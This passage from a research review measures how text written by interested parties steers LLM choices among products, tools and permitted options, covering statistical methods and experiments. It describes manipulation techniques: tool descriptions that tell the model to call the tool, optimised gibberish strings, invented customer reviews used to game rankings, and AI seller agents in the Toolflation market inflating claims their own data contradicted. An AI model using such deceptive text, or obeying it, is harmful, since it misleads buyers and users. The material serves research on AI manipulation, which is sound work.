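Here e is the standard error of each score, s is the standard deviation of the true effects, and κ is the average maximum of K standard normal draws, where K is the number of texts. κ is 1.03 for 4 texts, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. Suppose the true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 50 runs per text, the highest-scoring of 100 texts appears to shift the probability by 0.20 but really shifts it by 0.08. With 500 runs per text, the apparent shift is 0.13 and the real shift is 0.12. The extra runs make the score more accurate and help the search find a better text.

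If every text is compared with the same baseline estimate, an error in that estimate raises or lowers all the scores equally and doesn't affect which text wins. But the error remains in the reported shift, so a retest should include fresh baseline runs.

Hu and Tang measured the overstatement in programs that search for better instructions, where the score is accuracy instead of the probability of one option. GEPA, which rewrites prompts, started from an already strong prompt and used 16 questions to select new ones. The reported gains were 25.0 points on each of two classification tasks, but on 600 questions the search had never used, they were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

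In another set of experiments, models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Retesting the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of 3 points, so the retest needs its own sample size calculation.

Splitting the data is an alternative when fresh samples are hard to obtain. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeatedly divide the test questions, use one part to weight the candidate prompts and the other to score them, and average the results. For 44 combinations of model and budget, they tuned prompts for law questions by random search and compared this method with reporting the highest score. Repeated splitting correctly identified whether tuning had helped in 42 cases, while reporting the highest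 score did so in only 15. The test favours their method because its reference answer uses the same weighting rule, but the highest score was also too high on average in every setting they summarised.

Retesting the sponsor's paragraph on fresh runs gives a lower limit on the maximum shift. If the model chooses D in 45.1% of 400 fresh runs with the paragraph and 10% of 400 without it, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the shift is 0.30. The auditor can report that the maximum shift is at least 0.30, no matter how many paragraphs the search discarded.

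Retesting several finalists and reporting the best brings back some of the selection bias. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, offers Holm's correction for this. With ten finalists, the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least that large by chance alone) must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one misses its threshold. The library applies the correction to every comparison, including any the user might prefer to omit.

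### Why a measured distance is never zero

The estimated shift of a single target option, chosen in advance, is right on average because positive and negative errors cancel. Total variation distance ignores signs, so errors in every option add up. If two samples of n picks come from the same uniform distribution over k options, the distance between them averages about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\pi n}}$$

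With 100 picks in each sample, the spurious distance is 0.10 for four options, 0.17 for ten and 0.25 for twenty. A text with no effect would therefore seem to steer the model more as the list grew. Reducing the spurious distance to the same level takes three times as many runs with ten options as with four. The bias matters most when the true distance is small. In the running example, where the true distance is 0.351, 100 runs per condition would inflate the estimate by less than 0.01.

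Sampling noise is a worse problem for KL divergence. An option with a baseline probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 baseline runs. If the model then picks it even once with the text in place, the estimated $KL(q\|p)$ is infinite.

A permutation test accounts for the bias in a distance. The experimenter pools the picks from both conditions, reassigns them at random to two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the distance several thousand times. If the orders are paired, the experimenter reassigns picks only within each order. The p-value is the share of reassignments that produce a distance at least as large as the observed one.

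*Maya a1* (2026) uses a test of this kind on a question with 12 options, presenting 270 items in 24 random orders and comparing accuracy across the 12 possible positions of the correct option. For one version of the Maya model, accuracy differed by 1.4 points between the best and worst positions after adjusting for item difficulty. Shuffling the positions produced at least as much variation 57% of the time, so there was no evidence of a position effect. For an older model, Laya, the gap was 10.1 points (p < 0.001). Maya still changed its answer to 10.7% of the items when the order changed, another case where individual choices varied while the average stayed stable.

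### Targets that share a list

Many experiments target each option in a list in turn. Results from the same list tend to be similar because they share a request and a set of competing options, so ten targets from one list provide less information than ten from separate lists. Treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when accounting for the shared passages.

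If every list has m targets, correlation between results from the same list multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is that correlation. This factor is called the design effect. GEO-BENCH's 729 targets came from 83 lists, an average of 8.8 per list. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be about 3.3, and the 729 targets would provide about as much information as 220 independent ones.

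Repeated runs of the same task form clusters too. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, ran each of 36 tasks 13 times and reported design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. At a design effect of 12.4, 13 runs provided barely more information than one, and only more tasks would have helped.

The cluster bootstrap handles this without estimating ρ. For GEO-BENCH, the experimenter would draw 83 lists at random with replacement, keep all the measurements on each list together, and recompute the average shift. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Song and colleagues resampled clusters of questions from the same source this way, keeping all the models and orders together. They gave no interval for groups with fewer than 20 questions or fewer than eight independent units, because resampling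 a handful of clusters gives little information about the clusters that nobody sampled.

Miller's clustered formula is an alternative to resampling. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the formula remains valid when the degree of similarity within clusters varies from one cluster to another, whereas a simple mixed-effects model assumes it is the same in every cluster.

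### Tests for change in a black-box model

Researchers who monitor commercial models have much the same problem, since they can see only outputs and want to know whether two sets of them came from the same distribution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats this as a two-sample hypothesis test that compares a provider's model with a trusted copy at the same decoding settings. For steering, the two samples come from the same model with and without the stakeholder's text.

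*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) tests the effect of replacing one word in a prompt. The researchers sample many outputs from each version of the prompt and calculate the energy distance, which is twice the average difference between outputs from different versions, minus the average difference within the first version and the average difference within the second. For full sentences, they measure differences in meaning. For picks from a permitted set, the difference can be 0 if two picks match and 1 if they don't.

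In the running example, the flip rate was 77.8%. Two baseline picks differ 70.0% of the time, and two picks made with the paragraph differ 68.9% of the time, so the energy distance is 2 × 0.778 − 0.700 − 0.689, or 0.167. Unlike the raw flip rate, the energy distance would be zero if the paragraph had no effect. But it measures only the size of the shift, not whether D gained or lost.

An experimenter can check how small a change a test can detect. *You've Changed* (2025) replaces a growing share of one model's outputs with another's and looks for the share at which the test detects the change. Here, replacing 5% of the baseline picks with D should trigger the test if it can detect a shift of about that size.

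The model may also change during the experiment. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. If all the baseline runs came before such a change and all the runs with the paragraph came after it, the difference would look like steering. Alternating the two conditions spreads the change across both.

Their method detects such changes using prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer. At the lowest temperature, a slight change to the model can switch which of the two it outputs, whereas a prompt with one clearly most likely token keeps giving the same answer. They tried the method on 131 commercial endpoints and found suitable prompts for most of them, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier black-box methods. An auditor could send a few of these prompts throughout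 a steering experiment and rerun the baseline if the answers changed.

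## How much does a party gain by rewriting the description of its own option?

The closest tests use products and software tools instead of options approved by a vote. A model reads descriptions of several options and chooses one, and an interested party controls one of the descriptions. Rewriting that description made the model choose the party's option more often, with average gains from about 3 to about 80 percentage points. The gain depended on how similar the options were, how often the model chose the option before the rewrite, and what the new text was allowed to claim.

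### One new title among eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that displays eight products in two rows of four. A buyer model receives a screenshot and puts one product in the cart. The prompt specifies only a good product for a typical person, so several choices are defensible, as in a permitted set. The products were real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

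For each category, the researchers recorded 200 choices with the products in random positions. They then drew one product at random from those that had sold at least once. GPT-4.1, acting for the seller, received the page, the product's features and every competitor's sales, and suggested a new title. Its instructions ruled out invented features and irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffles, changing only the title. Because each page had eight products and those with no sales were excluded from the draw, the drawn product's starting share averages at least 12.5%.

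| Buyer model | Average gain, points | 95% interval | Largest gains, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 | Toilet paper 15.4, iPhone cover 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 | 3.1 to 8.2 | Mousepad 21.8, office lamp 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 | 2.1 to 7.5 | iPhone cover 23.6, toothpaste 9.0 |

The new title made no statistically significant difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of category and buyer. The six gains in the table account for nearly all of the average gains. With categories weighted equally, the other six products gained an average of about 1.2 points with GPT-4.1 and 1.0 with Gemini, and lost about 0.5 with Claude. The six gains are also the largest of the 24 results, so they are probably somewhat too high, because picking the largest results favors those raised by chance, as it does when picking the best score in a search.

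The intervals apply only to these eight products. They are about as wide as random variation in 1,600 trials per condition would make them, which leaves no allowance for differences between products. If we treat the eight as a sample of all products, the standard errors rise from about 1.3 points to at least 2.2 for Claude and about 3 for the other two, and none of the averages differs significantly from zero. The experiment shows that a new title can produce a large gain for some products, but it gives little basis for predicting the gain for a product outside the eight.

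The mousepad shows what kind of edit can work. The old title, for a desk mat made by Aothia, listed several names for the same thing and left "waterproof" and the dimensions until near the end. The new one opened with the size and material, moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" forward, and cut some of the repetition. The only new descriptive word was "large", and the old title already gave the measurements, so nearly all of the 21.8-point gain with GPT-4.1 as the buyer came from presentation. The same product gained 5.3 points with Claude as the buyer and 2.0 points with Gemini, though the Gemini gain was not significant. The sales data for this rewrite came from GPT-4.1's own purchases, which may be why the title worked best on GPT-4.1.

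The seller made only one attempt per product, so these results are weak lower bounds on the maximum shift.

### Where the product sits on the page

Allouah and colleagues measured the effect of position in a separate experiment with 500 random page layouts per category, in which they also varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They fitted a conditional logit model, which is the softmax formula from the running example with each product's logit written as a sum of separate effects for position, price and so on. The fitted effects can be used to calculate how often a buyer would pick each of eight products that differed only in position.

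| Buyer model | Share in the worst position | Share in the best position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.4% (bottom row, first column) | 27.0% (top row, second column) |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.2% (bottom row, third column) | 37.4% (top row, first column) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.8% (bottom row, second column) | 20.1% (top row, third column) |

Moving an option from the worst position to the best gains it 14 to 33 points, several times the average gain from a new title, so in any single decision an option with a good title can easily lose if its position is bad. Telling Claude or GPT-4.1 to ignore position made no significant difference, and position still mattered when the models read a text list instead of a screenshot.

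The same model allows a comparison between new titles and ordinary product facts. For a product with a 10% share, raising the average rating by a tenth of a star lifts the share to 15.4% with Claude, 20.3% with GPT-4.1 and 16.0% with Gemini. For each buyer, this gain is larger than the average gain from a new title. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop lifts the share to 24.3%, 19.9% and 42.6% respectively, but sellers can't award themselves the badge.

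Estimates of what a position is worth vary widely between experiments. In the mock shop, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could charge 113% more with Claude, 91% more with GPT-4.1 and 17% more with Gemini without losing sales. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which also measures influences on AI shoppers as price differences, puts the value of position at no more than 3.2% of the price for models that respond strongly to price, and at 14.0% for GPT-4o mini. It also reports that position bias becomes nearly deterministic when the shopper works from images. This may explain part of the gap, since the mock shop's buyers worked from screenshots.

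### Identical tools with different descriptions

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the options equal in quality by giving the model two copies of the same software tool. The tasks came from a public benchmark that provides one suitable tool for each task. One copy kept its original description and the other had an edited one. Each pair appeared in both orders, so if an edit had no effect, each copy would get half of the total use.

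The most elaborate edit made the description longer and added a usage example, along with claims that the tool was the most effective for its purpose, actively maintained, and trusted by OpenAI and by over 100,000 users. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of 12.2 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 69.6% and 6.2%, or 11.2 to 1.

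Dividing the edited copy's rate by the sum of the two rates makes these ratios comparable with the shopping results. The edit raised the copy's share from 50% to 92.4% for GPT-4.1 and 91.8% for Qwen, a gain of about 42 points out of a possible 50. "Eleven times the usage" compares the edited copy with its rival, but the edited copy's share did not quite double from its 50% baseline.

The shares only approximate selection probabilities, because a model could call both copies or neither. The paper gives no error bars, but with 258 tasks, each in two orders, the 95% margin on a share near 92% is at most about four points.

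The ratio of 11 is for those two models. The combined edit also did well on a larger set of tasks with ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen, but by a much smaller margin.

| Edit | Usage, edited : original | Share of the edited copy |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive sentence alone | 81.8% : 7.3% | 91.8% |
| Combined edit | 56.3% : 18.3% | 75.5% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 61.8% : 30.5% | 67.0% |
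| Usage example | 53.2% : 31.5% | 62.8% |
| "Trusted by OpenAI" | 55.1% : 39.4% | 58.3% |
| Longer description | 48.1% : 39.0% | 55.2% |
| Claim of over 100,000 users | 51.8% : 43.6% | 54.3% |
| Professional or casual tone | about 46.5% : 44% | 51.4% |

The assertive sentence calls the tool the most effective one for its purpose and adds that the model should call it whenever possible. Tools with only this sentence added beat the originals by more than tools with the combined edit did. The difference was clearest with OpenAI's o4-mini, where the assertive copy received all of the use but the copy with the combined edit received only 54.6%. Adding more persuasive language does not always help, so a stakeholder would have to test each version.

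Changing the tone had almost no effect on the models' choices, so they were responding to claims rather than style. But none of the claims was a good reason to prefer the edited copy, because both copies were the same tool and the facts could not favour either one. In the mousepad example, by contrast, putting true facts in a better order swayed the buyer.

Banning the part of the assertive sentence that tells the model what to do would remove only a small part of the shift. Faghih and colleagues also tested the sentence without that instruction, leaving only the claim that the tool was the most effective for its purpose. The tool still got 81.5% of the use from GPT-4.1 and 76.1% from Qwen, compared with about 88% from both when the instruction was included. A group would therefore also have to ban claims that nobody can check.

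The experiment also shows that position largely determined the choice when both copies had the same description, but mattered much less once one description stood out. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the copy listed first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, and Qwen never used the second. Yet Qwen gave the copy with the combined edit a share of 91.8% across both orders. Even if Qwen always chose that copy when it was listed first, it must have chosen it about 84% of the time when it was listed second.

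A party gains far less from an edit when its rival makes one too. When one description had the combined edit and the other had the assertive sentence, the ten models used the two options at nearly equal average rates, 38.3% and 36.8%.

### From last place to first

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains with a method called CORE. The researchers collected 200 products in each of 15 categories, along with the ten results that Amazon's search returned for each. A language model read the ten results and wrote a ranked list of recommendations. The target was always the last of the ten, and the researchers could only add text to its entry.

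They tried three kinds of text. The "string" is 20 tokens of gibberish, optimised with gradients on a model that imitates the real ranker. The other two come from a loop in which a writing model drafts an argument for putting the target first, the real ranker produces a list that includes this text, and a second model revises the draft until the list is close enough to the desired one. The "reasoning" version presents the argument as a comparison of the products, and the "review" version presents it as a customer's account of buying the item.

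Before the edits, the target never reached the top five. With the better of the two looped texts, it ranked first in 80.3% of trials, in the top three in 86.6% and in the top five in 91.4%, averaged over all models and categories. The table gives results for home and kitchen products.

| Ranker | Best text | First place | Top three | Top five | First place with a string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
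| GPT-4o | Reasoning | 81.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Review | 83.5% | 89.5% | 94.5% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 | Reasoning | 83.5% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 34.0% |
| Grok-3 | Review | 78.5% | 85.0% | 90.5% | 30.5% |

If the user takes the top recommendation, the first-place rate works as an average selection probability. The other two rates have no equivalent in a procedure that picks a single option.

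The choice of stand-in affects how well the string method works. Strings optimised on Llama-3.1-8B reached first place in 30.5% to 34.0% of trials, depending on the ranker. The range was 26.0% to 29.5% with Vicuna-13B as the stand-in and 21.5% to 26.0% with Mistral-7B. Using Mistral-7B instead of Llama-3.1-8B therefore lowered the success rate by 8 or 9 percentage points, or about a quarter.

Models write and revise the looped texts using feedback from the real ranker, so no stand-in is needed. By default, the same model served as writer, reviser and ranker. Replacing either the writer or the reviser with a competitor's model lowered the first-place rate by at most 8.5 points, so a stakeholder who can query the tie-breaker would lose little by writing with a different model.

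The jump from 0% to 80% exaggerates the text's effect. The rankers mostly kept the order of the search results, so a product in last place started with almost no chance of ranking first. In a shuffled list of ten, the average product would start with a 10% chance. In GEO-BENCH, with shuffled lists, tighter limits on the text and a much smaller ranker, the best method moved only 24% of targets to first place.

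There are also two reasons to want a replication. First, the loop stops as soon as a ranking is close enough to the desired one, and the experimental section describes no retest of the finished texts on fresh runs. Second, the results are oddly uniform. The string's first-place rate on Grok-3 is between 30.5% and 35.0% in eleven of the categories, whereas rates from independent samples of 200 products would normally span about ten percentage points.

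Jin and colleagues ran one test in which three products competed in all six orders, one with a review text, one with a reasoning text and one with a string. With GPT-4o as the ranker, position mattered a great deal between the two persuasive texts. The review text won 75.0% of the time when it came first and the reasoning text second, but 30.0% when the two swapped places. The string never won more than 7.5%, even at the top of the list. Averaged over the six orders, the review text won 55%, the reasoning text 40% and the string 5%.

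A review from an invented customer is a lie that any sensible rule for stakeholders would forbid, but the rule would be hard to enforce by reading the text. Twenty human annotators judged 18.4% of the review texts to be manipulated, compared with 12.0% of the unedited descriptions and 98.5% of the strings.

### From products to permitted options

The experiments start from different baselines, so the table compares them by change in log-odds. The last column applies each change to option D in the running example, which starts at 0.10.

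| Experiment | Options | Share before | Share after | Change in log-odds | D would rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New title, GPT-4.1 as buyer | 8 | about 12.5% | about 18% | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Combined edit to a tool, ten models | 2 | 50% | 75.5% | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Assertive sentence, ten models | 2 | 50% | 91.8% | 2.42 | 0.55 |

The sponsor's imaginary paragraph, which raises D to 0.451, falls within this range. CORE has no entry because log-odds are undefined at a baseline of zero.

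These figures are rough guides, because the options in a permitted set differ from both products and duplicate tools. Two copies of a tool differ only in their descriptions, so even a weak cue can decide the model's choice. The eight products also differed in price, rating and brand, so the title was only one of several possible influences. Four proposals that have passed the same vote probably fall somewhere between these two cases. They could still differ greatly in ways that affect the model's choice, since a vote measures what the voters want, not how similar the options look to a model.

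The experiments also allowed very different kinds of text. The shop's titles could only rearrange or restate known features, the tool edits added unsupported claims, and CORE's reviews were fictional. The party never added a true, relevant fact that the model couldn't have learned otherwise. The results therefore don't show how much of a shift would remain if a group allowed new facts but required evidence for them.

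### Newer models and rival sellers

The models that acted as buyers and rankers in these three experiments are all old by the standards of late 2026, and no rerun on the newest models seems to have appeared. A rerun would be useful because changing the model version can shift the choices. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version, one Kenmore product's share in the mock shop fell by 25.6 points, although no seller had changed anything.

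*Advertising to Agents* (2026) tests optimised tool descriptions on somewhat newer models. When choosing between two tools, GPT-5.4-mini picked the optimised one every time, GPT-5.4-nano 85% of the time, and Claude Sonnet about 63% of the time. The paper reports these results as excesses over an even split, of 0.500, 0.350 and 0.129 respectively. With five tools, where an even share would be 20%, three of the four models tested picked the optimised tool in every trial.

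In some of these tests, the tool with the optimised description was worse for the task. When it covered only the United States and the question was about another country, the models other than Claude never picked it in two of the test settings. When it returned five results instead of ten for a task that needed broad coverage, GPT-5.4-mini picked it in 100% of trials and DeepSeek in 97.5%. The description outweighed a difference of degree but not an outright failure to meet the request. Permitted options usually differ by degree, because the vote or rule should already have removed any that fail outright.

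The most recent evidence comes from a market in which every seller rewrites. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put ten real data tools for Amazon on one list and ten for Instagram on another. The buyers were Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Each buyer saw only the descriptions, in a new random order for each of 360 questions. Each tool had a seller agent that rewrote the tool's description over many rounds, instructed only to get it selected more often. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would succeed.

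They repeated the market with five models as sellers. Under all five, the descriptions claimed more and more over time, including data that the tools usually failed to return. Gemini 3.8 Flash's final Amazon descriptions each contained an average of 4.7 claims contradicted by the seller's own sample of the tool's output, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. In the market with the most inflated claims, sellers copied one another until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart by their descriptions and chose by list position instead. The buyers' success rate on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking at random.

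Because all ten sellers rewrote their descriptions at once, the experiment can't show what any one of them gained by it. But in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform, the most capable tool ended with a share at least ten points lower than it had with the original descriptions. With four of the five seller models, the choices it lost went to other capable tools and the buyers' success rate held up, so monitoring only that rate would not have revealed the loss.

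## Are some models harder to steer than others?

Suppose one model already picks D 90% of the time and another picks it 10% of the time. D's sponsor can gain at most 10 percentage points with the first model and up to 90 with the second, so the second will usually look easier to steer even if both respond to text in the same way. Headroom is the gap between a model's baseline rate and 100%, and differences in headroom distort many published comparisons of models.

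### Correcting for headroom

An obvious correction is to divide the shift by the headroom, which gives the share of the possible gain that a text produced. The table shows this share at three baselines for the sponsor's paragraph, which adds 2 to D's logit.

| Baseline | After the paragraph | Shift | Share of headroom | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.451 | 0.351 | 39% | 2.0 |
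| 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 76% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.085 | 85% | 2.0 |

The paragraph has an equally strong effect in all three cases. Yet the model that starts at 0.90 looks the hardest to steer when measured by the shift and the easiest when measured by the share of headroom. The change in log-odds avoids this problem, but it can't be used when a model picks the target in every run, which happens in several of the experiments below.

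Another solution is to make each permitted option the target in turn and average the shifts. The baseline probabilities of four options always add up to 1, so they average 0.25, and the average shift can't exceed 0.75 for any model. Models with strong preferences will still shift less. If one option starts at 0.97 and the others at 0.01 each, adding 2 to each option's logit in turn gives an average shift of 0.05, compared with 0.46 for a model that starts with all four at 0.25. That difference is worth reporting because a model with such a strong preference really is harder to steer.

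### An early steerability index

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, built an index for personas. They put a few statements typical of a trait, such as agreeableness, into the model's system prompt as principles to abide by. They then asked yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say other statements of the same kind. The answers place the model on a scale from 0 (every answer goes against the trait) to 1 (every answer fits it). The index for steering toward the trait is

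$$\gamma^+ = \frac{W(p,\hat p^+) - W(p_k^+,\hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+,\hat p^-)}$$

Here p describes the model's baseline answers, $p_k^+$ its answers after k statements, and $\hat p^+$ and $\hat p^-$ the answers of a model steered fully in each direction. W is the Wasserstein distance, which here is roughly the difference between average scores.

Suppose a model starts with an agreeableness score of 0.70 and agreeable statements raise it to 0.90. Its distance from full agreeableness falls from 0.30 to 0.10, so the index is 0.20. If disagreeable statements lower the score from 0.70 to 0.20, its distance from full disagreeableness falls by 0.50, so the index in that direction is 0.50. If statements move the score in the opposite direction to the one intended, the index is negative.

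Miehling and colleagues use "steering capacity" to mean the distance from the baseline to full steering, and they describe the index as relative to that capacity. But the formula divides by the length of the whole scale rather than by the capacity. A single option's probability runs from 0 to 1, so the index equals the shift, which is 0.351 in the running example. A model that starts at 0.90 still can't score above 0.10.

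This complicates one of the main findings, that models were easier to steer away from a trait than toward it. The table gives the average results for personality traits after a single statement.

| Model | Toward the trait | Away from it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
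| Granite-13B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Granite-7B | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Some of the asymmetry may arise because a model that starts high on a trait has more room to move down than up. Adding the upward and downward shifts removes the effect of the baseline and gives the distance between the model's scores after opposite statements. By this measure, a single sentence moved Llama-3-8B across 86% of the scale but Granite-7B across only 26%, so these models did differ in how easily they could be steered.

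Miehling and colleagues concluded that more sophisticated models were more steerable, because their scores rose higher and levelled off after fewer statements. In both the Granite and Phi families, the larger model moved further than the smaller one. But size is a poor guide across families, because Granite-13B is bigger than either Llama and moved less than half as far. All six models are small by current standards. The system prompt also told them to abide by the statements, so the index partly measures how well they follow instructions, whereas a tie-breaker is only supposed to weigh what a sponsor writes.

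### Seven models under thirteen conditions

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger persona test on seven commercial models. Each model answered a 70-item political questionnaire on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. In 12 conditions, the system prompt described a persona that was economically left, economically right, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, at one of three intensities. The thirteenth condition had no persona. Ten repetitions produced 63,700 responses in total. The questionnaire has no correct answers, so it is a reasonable analogue of a permitted set, although the personas were again instructions and not advocacy.

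The condition explained 88% of the variance in scores on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition. The model's identity explained 2.5% and 0.7%. The share for model identity measures how much the seven models' average scores, taken over all the conditions, differ from one another, so a small share doesn't show that the models are about equally steerable.

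Suppose two opposite personas move model X to 10 and 90 on a scale of 100, and move model Y only to 40 and 60. Both models average 50, so model identity explains none of the variance. Persona explains 74%, and the interaction between persona and model explains the other 26%. X moves four times as far as Y, and this difference in steerability appears only in the interaction term. In the audit, the interaction explained 8.4% of the variance on the economic axis and 5.1% on the society axis, three to seven times as much as model identity.

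The shares also depend on what the experimenter varies. Bućan and colleagues wrote their personas to span the political range, so the personas were likely to account for a large share. In another audit they cite, which kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire, model identity explained more than 90%.

The distance each model moved from its own baseline is easier to interpret. Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview moved 33 points on average, GPT-5 moved 31, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4.3 moved 29, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite moved 26, and DeepSeek v3.1 moved 24. The confidence intervals overlap so much that Bućan and colleagues only divide the models into a more mobile group of three and a less mobile group of four.

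Headroom also affects how far models move left or right. The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved models 52 points on average, compared with 38 for its left-wing counterpart. This doesn't show that the models are easier to steer right, because six of the seven started on the left and had further to move in that direction. They ended up 8 points from the left-wing extreme under the left-wing persona and 11 points from the right-wing extreme under the right-wing one.

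Steering can also saturate, meaning that a stronger text stops producing a larger effect. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers with the radical left persona than with the intermediate one. An experimenter who tested only the radical persona would underestimate how far those five models can move, and could rank them wrongly against the two whose answers kept moving left.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. A refusal floor is the share of questions that a model declines to answer however the prompt is framed. Bućan and colleagues leave missing answers out of the scores, so a model that refused half the questions and moved 40 points on the rest would still get a score of 40 points. The floor seems to have been low, though they checked this only for DeepSeek, which refused in 5 of 420 cases when explicitly allowed to. When a model serves as a tie-breaker, a refusal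 leaves the group without a pick, so it makes sense to count refusals as a separate outcome.

How often a model answers neutrally matters more, because a model that starts in the middle has room to move in every direction. Without a persona, Qwen chose the neutral answer 82% of the time and Gemini 6%, so some of Qwen's apparent steerability may come from starting with no opinion. A tie-breaker with no initial preference among the permitted options would be in the same position.

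The gap between models widened when the personas had unusual combinations of views, such as left-wing economics with authoritarian government. In this smaller test, Qwen, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi could reach positions covering 31% to 39% of the political map, while Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini covered only 13% to 15%. Grok came second here but had been in the less mobile group in the main experiment, so a model's rank can change with the kind of persona it is given.

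The models tended to shift on the same questions. Correlations between their question-by-question shifts averaged 0.34 to 0.46 for the mildest personas and 0.66 to 0.81 for the most extreme. This suggests that a forceful text that works on one model will often work on another, but the effect of a mild text is harder to predict without testing.

### Measuring beyond the ceiling

Once a model picks the target every time, making the text stronger can't change the result, and two models at 100% look identical. *A Cue's Hidden Price* avoids this problem by making the target more expensive. A model chooses between two matched products, one of which has an extra sentence in its description, and the experimenters raise that product's price until the model picks it only half the time. With GPT-4o, six kinds of sentence led the model to pick the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but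 the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

The method works well for comparing texts on one model, but comparing models is harder because the premium depends on how sensitive the model is to price as well as on the sentence. Nova Micro picked the more expensive of two otherwise identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more, and some sentences still led it to choose the more expensive product at more than double the price. Those high premiums reflect Nova Micro's low sensitivity to price more than the strength of the sentences.

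Leaving out such models doesn't fully solve the problem. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet both almost never chose the more expensive of two identical products at a 10% premium, yet a recommendation from experts was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o and 1.6% to Claude Sonnet. Expert recommendations may influence Claude less, or Claude may switch to the cheaper product at even the smallest price difference. The 10% test can't distinguish these explanations, because both models are already at the bottom of its scale.

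Some differences between models are too large to be artefacts of this kind. When choosing between two matched products at equal prices, GPT-4o chose the one described as having only a few left in stock 95% of the time, and Claude Sonnet chose it 19% of the time. An even split would have been neutral, so the same description helped the seller with GPT-4o and hurt the seller with Claude Sonnet. A single steerability score could not show this difference in direction.

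### Nudges compared with people

Nudges, such as marking one option as the default, also work on people, so we can compare models with people. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested eight models on a game that people had played in an earlier experiment. Players choose one of several baskets of prizes. They can spend points to reveal what is in a basket before deciding, and their score is the value of the chosen basket minus the points they spent.

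People ended up with a particular basket 51% of the time when it had no label and 88% of the time when the game offered it as the default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took the default every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about 90% of the time, much like people. But a large response to a nudge isn't necessarily a mistake. Accepting this default was usually sensible, because it was the basket with the most prizes in total. Offering it raised people's average score from 161 points to 175, and the models that always took it averaged about 180.

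The models' choices were harder to justify when the suggestion came early. In these rounds, the game recommended one of six baskets at random before the player did anything, and revealed its largest prize count. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the rates for the eight models ranged from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku. Every model also scored worse than people in these rounds.

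The comparison between people and models came out differently with other nudges. When the suggestion arrived after the player had already chosen, people switched 34% of the time, o3-mini 15% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 13%. Cherep and colleagues also highlighted one type of prize by making it cheaper to reveal. 81% of people then looked there first, a higher rate than for most of the models, though Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 98% of the time. They describe all the models as hypersensitive, which fits the results for early suggestions much better than the overall results for highlighting. A single ranking of the models wouldn't hold for every nudge, because o3-mini always took the default but usually ignored a late suggestion.

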